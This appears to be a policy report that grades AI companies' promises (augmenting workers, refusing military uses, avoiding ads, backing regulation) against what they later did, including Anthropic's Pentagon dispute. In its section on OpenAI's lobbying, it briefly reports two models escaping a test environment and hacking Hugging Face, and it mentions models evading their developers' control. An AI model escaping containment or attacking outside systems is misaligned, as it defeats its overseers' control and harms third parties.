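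Benioff also had a reason to give the agents as much credit as possible, because a large saving at Salesforce would be a good advertisement for them. ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support* noted that he called Salesforce "customer zero" for its own product. His numbers don't fit together very well. In July he said that agents were resolving 85% of customer service queries, but on the podcast he said they handled half of the conversations. He may have been measuring different things.

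The September 2024 statement counts as *narrowed*. Salesforce still employed thousands of support staff alongside the agents, but far fewer than before, and the agents had taken over a large share of the work. Benioff's July remark isn't rated as a prediction because much of the reduction had probably already happened. It was a misleading description of Salesforce's own support desk at the time, which is arguably worse than a wrong forecast.

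### How people use Claude

The Anthropic Economic Index tracks whether people collaborate with Claude or delegate work to it. Researchers use Claude to sort a large sample of conversations into five patterns, two of which count as automation. In a *directive* conversation, someone hands over a task, such as translating a document. In a *feedback loop*, they ask for something and then for changes to it, such as making an email more casual.

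Three patterns count as augmentation. In *task iteration*, the person and Claude develop a piece of work together. In *learning*, the person asks for an explanation, and in *validation*, the person asks Claude to check something. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) gives "let's write this report together" as an example of augmentation.

On Claude.ai, the chat service, the balance has moved back and forth:

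| Month of data | Augmented | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% |
| February 2026 | 53% | Not stated |

The shares for 2025 come from the index's January edition (Anthropic, 2026). Its figures for the first month differ slightly from the 57% and 43% that HR Dive reported from the original study. The February figure comes from PPC Land. Anthropic suggested that new features, such as memory of earlier conversations, might have encouraged more collaboration in autumn 2025. The change over the whole period was fairly small.

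Businesses that connect their own software to Claude delegate much more than people using Claude.ai. They connect through a programming interface, or API, which lets software send requests without anyone typing into a chat window. In the September 2025 edition, Anthropic classified 77% of business use through the API as automation, compared with about half of use on Claude.ai. Businesses commonly use the API to automate support for billing and payment problems, which resembles the later stage of the invented support desk.

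The automated share of API use then fell sharply in February 2026, while Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, made up a growing part of the traffic, according to the index's March edition (Anthropic, 2026). Claude Code breaks a large job into many small requests. A classifier that processes one request at a time could easily miss that a programmer has handed over the whole job, so the fall may reflect how automation was measured more than a growing preference for collaboration among businesses.

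For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) also rated how much Claude decided for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in chat or Cowork, the agent for office work. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more when they did the same kinds of task. For blog posts, the median conversation in chat or Cowork had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. The gap narrowed to 0.26 points among sessions that used Sonnet-class models.

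Anthropic concluded that the product probably matters more than the model. Some of the difference could still come from the users, because people may choose Claude Code in order to delegate. But the comparison fits the idea that a company can push customers towards automation through product design, without changing the model.

None of these categories records who would have done the work without Claude. Someone who spends an hour writing a report with Claude may have stopped paying a freelance writer, but the index would count this as augmentation. It would count telling Claude to translate a letter as automation, even if the letter might otherwise have gone untranslated and no translator lost work.

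### What the company designs and what the customer decides

An AI company decides what its product does by default, when the product asks for approval and how customers pay for it, while customers decide whether to keep their staff. A company's stated philosophy could plausibly predict its own decisions, but it is unlikely to predict what thousands of employers will do with the product.

Pricing is a useful check because it shows when a company benefits from automation. Microsoft named its assistant Copilot to suggest that the user stays in control, and it charges businesses for each employee who has it. If those businesses cut their office staff, Microsoft may sell fewer licenses. Salesforce initially charged $2 for each conversation that Agentforce handled, and Intercom, another maker of support software, charges 99 cents for each customer problem its agent resolves. Under this kind of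 pricing, companies earn more as their agents take over more of the work. Outsiders have good reason to doubt a company's claim that it wants to augment support staff if it charges only when no human is needed.

Customers' decisions can differ from what either the slogan or the price suggests. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), interviewees at 58 companies that use Claude reported few layoffs but reduced hiring. Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, reports that two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, and only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reduction came from companies that expected to grow without adding staff. One company cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after an agent started checking documents against its rules.

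Another company decided it did not need junior analysts because its executives could now use AI to query its databases themselves. The AI augmented the executives and replaced analysts the company would otherwise have hired, so a developer could describe the same product as augmenting workers or as replacing them. Anthropic interviewed its own customers, who may not be typical, and their reports of saving on hiring help it sell its agents.

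Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been much blunter about jobs than his company's marketing. In May 2025 he warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Releases Report that Suggests AI Has ‘Potential’ to Displace Workers*. Amodei repeated the warning in 2026, according to Solis's *The Companies That Win With AI Won’t Just Cut Costs*. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept expanding its workplace agents and launched Cowork in January 2026.

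Amodei's warning and the description of agents that "work alongside humans" can both be true, since agents could work alongside senior employees while firms stop hiring junior ones. Something like this seems to be happening at Anthropic itself. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that junior technical positions made up a smaller share of the company's hiring as its use of agents grew. By August 2026, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked.

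Entry-level technical recruits fell from nearly 30% of Anthropic's hires to 9% after March 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026). Because Anthropic was growing quickly, the smaller share does not necessarily mean it hired fewer junior recruits. Outside researchers also questioned Anthropic's motives for publishing its report, since the company was about to sell shares to the public and the findings made its agents look powerful. The same suspicion applies to Amodei's warnings. Still, his warnings would have been a better guide to what employers would do with Claude than the word "collaborator". The promise that agents will work alongside humans is untestable, because it would remain true if a firm kept one person and dismissed the rest.

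National employment figures can't show whether a company has kept a promise to augment workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records and found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. The falls were concentrated in occupations where the Anthropic index showed more automation, so the distinction between augmenting and automating work seems to matter. But City AM reported that Anthropic's own labour-market study found only slower hiring, with no job losses from AI so far.

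To estimate how many jobs AI has removed, economists have to separate its effect from those of interest rates and over-hiring during the pandemic. Even if they settled on a total, it would combine products from many developers, used by employers with different plans. Employment could fall after a company released a product carefully designed to aid workers, or rise during a boom even if the company sold a complete replacement for them.

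| Statement and date | What incentives favoured | Later choice | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: aims for systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work (April 2018) | Little either way at first; automation once agents worked | Agents for coding, office work and errands from 2025 | Kept |
| Mechanize: will build simulated workplaces to automate all work (April 2025) | Automation, as AI developers wanted stronger agents | Training environments, starting with software development | Kept |
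| Salesforce: agents augment employees (September 2024) | Automation, which cut costs and advertised the product | Agents handled half of support conversations; support staff fell from 9,000 to about 5,000 | Narrowed |
| Anthropic: agents work alongside humans (2026) | Selling more agent use, whatever happened to staff | Customers decide how many people to keep | Untestable |

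## Uses that companies said they would refuse

A promise to refuse a particular use is easier to check than Anthropic's statement that its agents work alongside humans, which almost nothing an employer does could contradict. If a company says it won't build weapons and then signs a contract to build one, anyone who learns of the contract can see that it broke its promise. Breaking such a promise would also usually bring in a particular customer or a new source of revenue, so outsiders can often estimate what refusing would cost the company.

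A breach can still go undetected, because military contracts are often classified and a company may not know what a customer does with its model. The clearest evidence is usually a change in the company's published rules. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have all relaxed their rules on military work since the beginning of 2024.

### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Several thousand employees signed a letter of protest the following spring, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. On 7 June 2018 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI Principles that listed applications Google would not pursue. The list included weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". Pichai added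 that Google would still work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

That October, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some required certifications and might well have lost anyway, so withdrawing probably cost it much less than $10 billion.

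Google then gradually returned to defence work. In December 2022 it became one of four suppliers to a Pentagon cloud programme worth up to $9 billion. In 2024 it dismissed dozens of employees after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Staff pressure had led Google to make the pledge, but by 2024 the company was much less willing to give way to such pressure.

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the list of applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but it rules out no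 type of product. Hassabis had signed a public pledge against lethal autonomous weapons in 2018.

This report rates Google's 2018 list as *reversed*, though it lasted six years and eight months.

### OpenAI's and Meta's bans on military use

OpenAI's usage policy used to forbid weapons development and "military and warfare" applications. On 10 January 2024 the company rewrote the policy, dropping the military ban but still barring users from developing or using weapons. OpenAI said it wanted clearer, more easily applied rules. It also cited its cybersecurity work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and said the blanket ban had led people to think such useful work was prohibited.

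OpenAI reversed its ban on military use instead of just narrowing it. Read literally, the old wording could have stopped an army hospital from using ChatGPT to draft appointment letters. OpenAI could have fixed that with an exception for harmless work, but its later contracts went further. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker, to improve defences against drones. In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million for prototypes that included "warfighting" uses.

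Meta's rules for Llama 2, published in July 2023, prohibited military use and espionage. Meta kept the ban but in November 2024 made an exception for American defence and national security agencies and for contractors such as Lockheed Martin. It later extended the exception to allied governments. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that the United States and its allies would benefit if American open models, rather than Chinese ones, became the world's standard.

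A few days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early Llama model for military use. Meta could not recall the weights, so its ban mainly restrained people who respect licences, such as American defence contractors, and evidently did not restrain these researchers. Meta therefore gave up little by narrowing a ban it had not been able to enforce.

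### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic had also loosened its rules before its dispute with the Pentagon. In June 2024 it allowed selected government agencies to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but said that its other restrictions, including those on "the design or use of weapons", would remain. By early 2026 its military contracts kept only two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court opinion.

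*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gave different reasons for the two remaining limits. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) Amodei opposed mass domestic surveillance on principle. He wrote that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He added that such surveillance might be legal only because the law had not caught up with AI.

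His objection to fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person, was mostly practical. He thought they might one day be essential to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to control them. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make these weapons more reliable. If it decided that a future Claude was reliable enough, it could drop this limit and still claim to be consistent.

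### The Pentagon's demand

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the US Defense Department, ordered it to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. According to 吳 (2026), in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*, the department's position is that the armed forces and the law should determine how a model is used, and that a private company should not impose its own standards on the chain of command.

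The department had become more suspicious after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. According to media reports, Anthropic afterwards told Palantir, the contractor whose software the military uses to run Claude, that it was concerned about Claude's role in the operation. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions about a sensitive operation had "raised material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular military operation.

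On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until the 27th to accept the new term. The department threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to serve national defence. Amodei noted that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. He refused on 26 February. According to PBS, Anthropic said the department's latest offer came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will".

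The next day President Trump ordered most agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately and gave the Pentagon six months to do so. Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Taken literally, the ban would have covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose cloud marketplaces Anthropic relies on for much of its revenue.

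The formal letter, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, was much narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) interpreted it as barring contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, but not in their other work. He said Anthropic would sue, and offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost during the changeover. He also apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post about the dispute.

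### What the refusal cost

Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, which was small compared with its total revenue, but the label put more business at risk. Ten start-ups backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures that work with the Pentagon had stopped using Claude for defence and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Some customers with no military work probably hesitated too, though nobody outside Anthropic can count them.

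The military found Claude hard to remove. One contractor told WDEZ that career IT staff hated the order because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". The contractor also said that Grok, xAI's model, often gave inconsistent answers. The Pentagon missed its August deadline. In September, officials said they had moved about 90% of classified work to other models. The military was still using Claude in operations against Iran in early October, according to BBC sources cited by 吳.

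The US Defense Department then confirmed that it had stopped using Anthropic's models. It has expanded its work with OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the change had not hindered operations, though Belfiore (2026), in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, noted that he was speaking as a military contractor.

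Anthropic also made gains after the refusal. Claude topped Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend, and hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting the same limits. In November, Anthropic raised a record sum on the stock market. Amodei could not be certain of any of this in February, when he had to decide whether to risk a ban that might have cut Anthropic off from its cloud partners.

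### What OpenAI signed

Sam Altman announced OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, shortly after Hegseth labelled Anthropic a risk. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines" that bar using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two closely resemble Anthropic's limits.

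The contract, however, allows the department to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", much the same term that Anthropic had refused. Its clause on autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says later changes to laws or policies would not loosen the contract because it refers to the current ones, but the published wording gives a version date only for the directive on autonomous weapons.

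OpenAI relies on technical controls for much of the remaining protection. It runs the models in the cloud, keeps its own safety filters and has security-cleared staff involved. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model installed on the weapon itself, which the agreement doesn't permit. That restriction would probably rule out a drone that has to fight after losing contact with its base. The argument is less convincing for a weapon with a reliable data link, which could receive a target from a model in a data centre.

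Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the company's claims about surveillance "misleading at best". On 2 March, OpenAI and the department added wording that prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. This addresses Amodei's example of purchased records but covers only intentional surveillance. OpenAI also said intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The Intercept (2026) objected that OpenAI had offered no proof its limits would hold, and outsiders have seen only the passages OpenAI chose to publish.

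Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March over the agreement. OpenAI opposed the government's action against Anthropic and asked the department to offer every AI developer the same terms.

This section gives no verdict on OpenAI's red lines because OpenAI published them with the contract they describe. Both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted military customers and said they opposed the same two uses, but only Anthropic refused a contract that left the limits largely to the law. That difference would have been hard to predict only from how the two companies made money.

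### Two designations and two courts

The government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the courts have disagreed about them. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, a federal district judge in Northern California, ruled against the designation under the narrower law, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Her ruling lets the Pentagon choose another supplier but bars it from punishing Anthropic by ordering contractors to end unrelated business with the company (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

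On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It applied a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing, which covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to stop it from working. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that its motives did not matter, however noble. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech claim, finding that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

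Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law concerned deliberate sabotage and deception, and did not cover a supplier that openly enforces its own restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label. If she is right about that, the ruling makes similar refusals riskier for every supplier, including OpenAI.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. For now, the second designation stands, the Pentagon no longer uses Claude, and Anthropic has kept both limits.

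### The school strike in Minab

On 28 February, the day after Hegseth's deadline, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. A strike that morning hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 175 people, many of them children, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). American forces were choosing targets with the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that included Claude. The platform grew out of Project Maven, which Google had left after its employees protested.

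The New Republic's *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War* asked why the military was using Claude to select targets if Anthropic had taken such a principled stand on autonomous weapons. The Next Web (2026) reported that Amodei told Bloomberg the strike was "a really terrible thing to happen". He said he did not know what part Claude had played, because Anthropic cannot see exactly how the military uses its models. But he maintained that the use had not violated company policy, because "a human makes the final decision".

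Amodei is probably right as far as the policy's wording goes. Anthropic had ruled out weapons that select and attack targets without a person, and the public evidence doesn't show that such a weapon was used in Minab or that Claude chose the school. An article in Lawfare argued that the Pentagon, not AI, is to blame for such strikes. In 2015, years before they had chatbots, American forces killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan. Senators later demanded that the Pentagon release its findings on the Minab strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Senators demand Pentagon release Iran school strike investigation findings*.

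His reply is less reassuring about how much the policy protects civilians. The Next Web reported that the Pentagon struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how long anyone considered each target, because many officers can review targets at once and they may have prepared some before the war. But Anthropic's rule, as Amodei described it, sets no minimum review time, so a person who approves a target after a few seconds' thought has still made the final decision. If Anthropic can't see how the military uses Claude, it would also struggle to detect breaches of its limits.

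### Advertising in chatbots

Advertising is a simpler case because users can see the ads. In May 2024, Altman told an audience at Harvard that he considered ads "a last resort" for OpenAI's business and found the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling". He did not rule them out if they were the only way to give everyone access to good services.

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, and American users on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan began seeing them on 9 February. The company said the ads would not influence answers, it would not sell conversations to advertisers, and its more expensive plans would have no ads. It said its main reason was to widen access, which was close to Altman's original exception. Most of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, and every answer costs OpenAI money to produce.

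Altman's remark is untestable because only OpenAI could decide when it had run out of better options, and it never said what it would try first. It still had investors and subscribers to turn to. The tone of the remark suggested that ads would arrive much later than they did, if at all. In 2024, the number of people using ChatGPT for free would have been a better guide.

Anthropic announced on 4 February 2026 that Claude would remain free of ads. It promised not to show sponsored links beside conversations, let advertisers influence Claude's answers or include product placements that users had not requested. It argued that people bring personal problems and serious work to Claude, and that advertising would give the company a reason to prolong conversations or steer them towards a sale. A few days later it ran a Super Bowl commercial that mocked ads in chatbots. Altman called the commercial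 dishonest because OpenAI had said its ads would not work in the way Anthropic showed.

The promise still appears to hold in December 2026, so the verdict is *kept*. The promise is detailed enough for any user to notice a breach, though Anthropic also said it would explain its reasons if it ever had to reconsider. Keeping it has cost Anthropic relatively little so far, because the company sells mainly to businesses and Claude has far fewer free users to show ads to than ChatGPT does. Perplexity, an AI search company that had made no such promise, began phasing out its ads at about the same time because it feared losing users' trust. The choice is therefore weaker evidence of Anthropic's convictions than its refusal of the Pentagon's terms.

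### Why some refusals lasted

The narrowest refusals have held up best. OpenAI and Meta had ruled out all military use, and Google had ruled out a whole class of weapons. Each company could cite worthwhile work that its rule seemed to prevent, such as cybersecurity or helping democratic allies, and then loosen the rule much more than that work required. By 2026, Anthropic had already made most of these concessions and was defending two exceptions. According to Amodei, those exceptions had not slowed the military's use of Claude at all.

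A narrow promise is easier to keep partly because it forbids little. Refusing the two uses probably cost Anthropic hardly any revenue directly, but the government's reaction to the refusal cost it a lot. An outsider reading the contracts in 2025 would have badly underestimated how hard the limits would be to keep.

Support from staff and customers probably helps explain which companies gave way. The amount at risk doesn't explain it alone, since Anthropic risked far more than Meta did and held out. Google made its pledge when thousands of employees were demanding one, and dropped it after that pressure had weakened. OpenAI's and Meta's bans had no comparable group of defenders. Anthropic had employees who had joined for its safety mission and consumers who rewarded the refusal with downloads, so it also stood to lose by giving in. But it weakened its safety framework in the same weeks, which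 suggests that its firmness on military contracts didn't reflect a general habit of keeping promises.

The refusals that Anthropic has kept are also among the newest. Its public stand against the Pentagon and its promise about ads are both less than a year old. Google's pledge was about the same age in early 2019, and Google had just cited it when declining to compete for a $10 billion contract.

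| Statement and date | What incentives favoured | Later choice | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: no weapons, or surveillance that breaks accepted norms (June 2018) | Staff approval at first; defence contracts later | Deleted the pledge, February 2025 | Reversed |
| OpenAI: no military use (in force until January 2024) | Defence contracts | Deleted the ban; defence work from December 2024 | Reversed |
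| Meta: no military use of Llama (July 2023) | Political favour, at little cost | Exception for American defence users, November 2024 | Narrowed |
| Anthropic: restrictions on weapons remain for government customers (June 2024) | Defence contracts | Only two military limits left by early 2026 | Narrowed |
| Anthropic: no fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance (February 2026) | Giving way, to avoid the blacklist | Kept both limits and lost the Pentagon's business | Kept |
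| OpenAI: ads are a last resort (May 2024) | Ads, as most users pay nothing | Ads in ChatGPT from February 2026 | Untestable |
| Anthropic: Claude will stay free of ads (February 2026) | No ads, as businesses provide most revenue | No ads so far | Kept |

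## What companies ask of lawmakers

Anthropic could keep Claude free of ads whatever its competitors did, but some promises are much easier to keep if competitors have to keep them too. Suppose a developer says that outsiders should test every powerful model before release. The tests cost it $20 million, and while it waits for the results it loses $200 million in sales to rivals that skip them. If a law required these tests for everyone, the developer would still pay the $20 million, but it would lose far fewer sales because its rivals would have to wait too.

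A developer that sincerely wants testing should support a testing law more strongly than its rivals do. If it lobbies against one, the bill may have some other fault, or the developer may have wanted credit for testing without a duty to do it. Support for a law is ambiguous too, because a rule can hurt competitors more than the company that asks for it. An endorsement is stronger evidence of sincerity if it comes before lawmakers vote, when it may change the outcome and make enemies, than if it comes after the governor has signed, when it carries almost no risk.

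The fairest comparison is usually between a company's earlier and later requests to lawmakers, because lobbying is not a deployment choice.

### OpenAI's requests from 2023 to 2026

At the Senate hearing in May 2023 where Sam Altman called GPT-4 a tool, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would make. According to Tech Policy Press, Altman wanted a new agency to grant and revoke licences for any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities". Before release, models would have to pass specific tests, such as one for whether they could copy themselves and escape onto the internet, and independent experts would audit them. Altman wanted to spare small companies and open-source projects the strictest rules. He said the dividing line could be the amount of computing that went into a model, but he preferred to base it on dangerous abilities, such as helping to create new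 biological agents.

Under Altman's proposal, OpenAI would have been one of the first companies to need a licence. He also asked for more regulation than IBM, whose representative at the same hearing saw no need for a new agency. But Congress was not close to passing a licensing law, so he risked little by proposing one.

In 2024, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and test whether their models could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI argued that the bill would chill the AI economy and that Congress should set the rules. Google and Meta also opposed it. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, replied in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024) that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. He said that under the bill, companies would formalise safety evaluations they had already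 promised in public. SB 1047 also resembled part of what Altman had requested a year earlier. A company can reasonably prefer one federal law to fifty state laws, but no federal law was coming. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

In May 2025 Altman testified again, before a committee whose Republican chairman wanted light regulation. Tech Policy Press reported him saying that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous". Asked whether a federal agency should set AI standards, he answered, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, noted that he had mentioned safety dozens of times in 2023 and hardly at all in 2025. At both hearings his position was close to that of the senators in charge. His 2023 request counts as *reversed*.

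California was by then considering SB 53, a milder bill that relied mainly on disclosure. In August 2025 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom without naming the bill. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) proposed that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. OpenAI had just said it would sign the code, and it already had a federal agreement. The code contains duties similar to SB 53's, so Lehane was not asking for a complete exemption. But the federal agreement was voluntary and concerned tests of abilities relevant to national security, so it would have been a much easier way to comply.

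OpenAI didn't support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. In July 2026, two of its models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The new law's disclosure rules didn't cover the incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to make developers monitor models during training and evaluation, and to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

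OpenAI said it wanted to raise standards across the industry. It had also begun paying for such safeguards itself, at "great cost and delays to frontier research", Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Like the hypothetical developer, it now had good reason to want its rivals to face the same expense and delays, whether or not it cared about safety.

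Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new requirements could create a "moat" around established firms because start-ups would struggle to afford the staff and monitoring, though he thought the rules might be necessary. His objection depends on California later extending them to smaller companies, since the main duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI's largest rivals are above that threshold and could probably afford to comply. A stronger reason for suspicion is that OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, as attacks that get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, which excludes cases where a model evades controls only inside OpenAI.

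Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had followed OpenAI's conduct over SB 53, found its professed support for the law "a little funny". He still welcomed the specific request, because many policymakers had not realised that a model can be dangerous before release.

OpenAI's view of state laws also changed. In its letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) warned of a "patchwork of state rules". A year later it praised "reverse federalism", its name for states agreeing on similar rules that Congress can then adopt. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), published on 9 September, OpenAI backed four more California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors and another on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Lehane acknowledged that the company had previously declined to endorse some of them. All four had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI's support could only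 help by discouraging a veto.

OpenAI has since *narrowed* its August 2025 position. It still wants a single national standard, but it no longer asks California to accept federal agreements in place of the state's own rules. By late 2026 it was again calling for mandatory rules and independent assessment, much as Altman had in his 2023 testimony. That testimony matched what OpenAI said in 2026, but not what it said in 2024 and 2025, when California was deciding on bills.

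### Anthropic's letters, money and draft bill

Dario Amodei asked for legally required testing and auditing when he testified to the Senate in July 2023. A year later, Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if legislators amended it. It wanted California to drop a proposed new regulator and focus on punishing companies whose carelessness led to a catastrophe, instead of enforcing safety practices in advance. Legislators accepted several of the changes. In August 2024, Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain.

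In a long post in December 2026, reproduced in full in 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026), Amodei said he had spent weeks on SB 1047, had personally written several alternative structures for it and most of the letter proposing amendments, and had called the governor. He believed Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral. The larger companies still opposed the amended version, and Newsom vetoed it. Neither Amodei, who favored compromise, nor his critics, who favored the original bill, can therefore show that their approach would have succeeded.

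Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it, when the outcome was still uncertain. It said the bill would require what it and other leading developers already did, so complying would take little extra work. The political consequences were more serious. Amodei had publicly opposed an attempt in Congress that year to stop states from regulating AI, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators. Amodei wrote in his December post that the company's lobbying partly explained the hostility from parts of the government.

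He also wrote that Anthropic had later pushed in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts for laws stronger than SB 53, and had played a key part in passing the one in Illinois. In February 2026 the company gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The group was set up to counter Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman gave his own money, so his donation is weak evidence of OpenAI's official position. Anthropic took a side in an election, but with little financial sacrifice, since $20 million was about a tenth of one percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

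By mid-2026 Anthropic thought disclosure laws were no longer enough. Amodei wrote that the company's earlier requests had "felt like all that was possible", but that models' hacking abilities had since made the danger undeniable. In June the company proposed a framework that would require testing and let the government block dangerous models.

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had drafted from this framework and shown to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent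 evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that Anthropic's AI bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from two House members, and arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law. Hashim thought Anthropic's business interests had won. Other safety advocates were "viscerally angry", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthropic said the clause on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A bipartisan House draft had also proposed overriding state laws on AI model development for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan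 AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). But Anthropic had spent more than a year fighting for the states' right to regulate.

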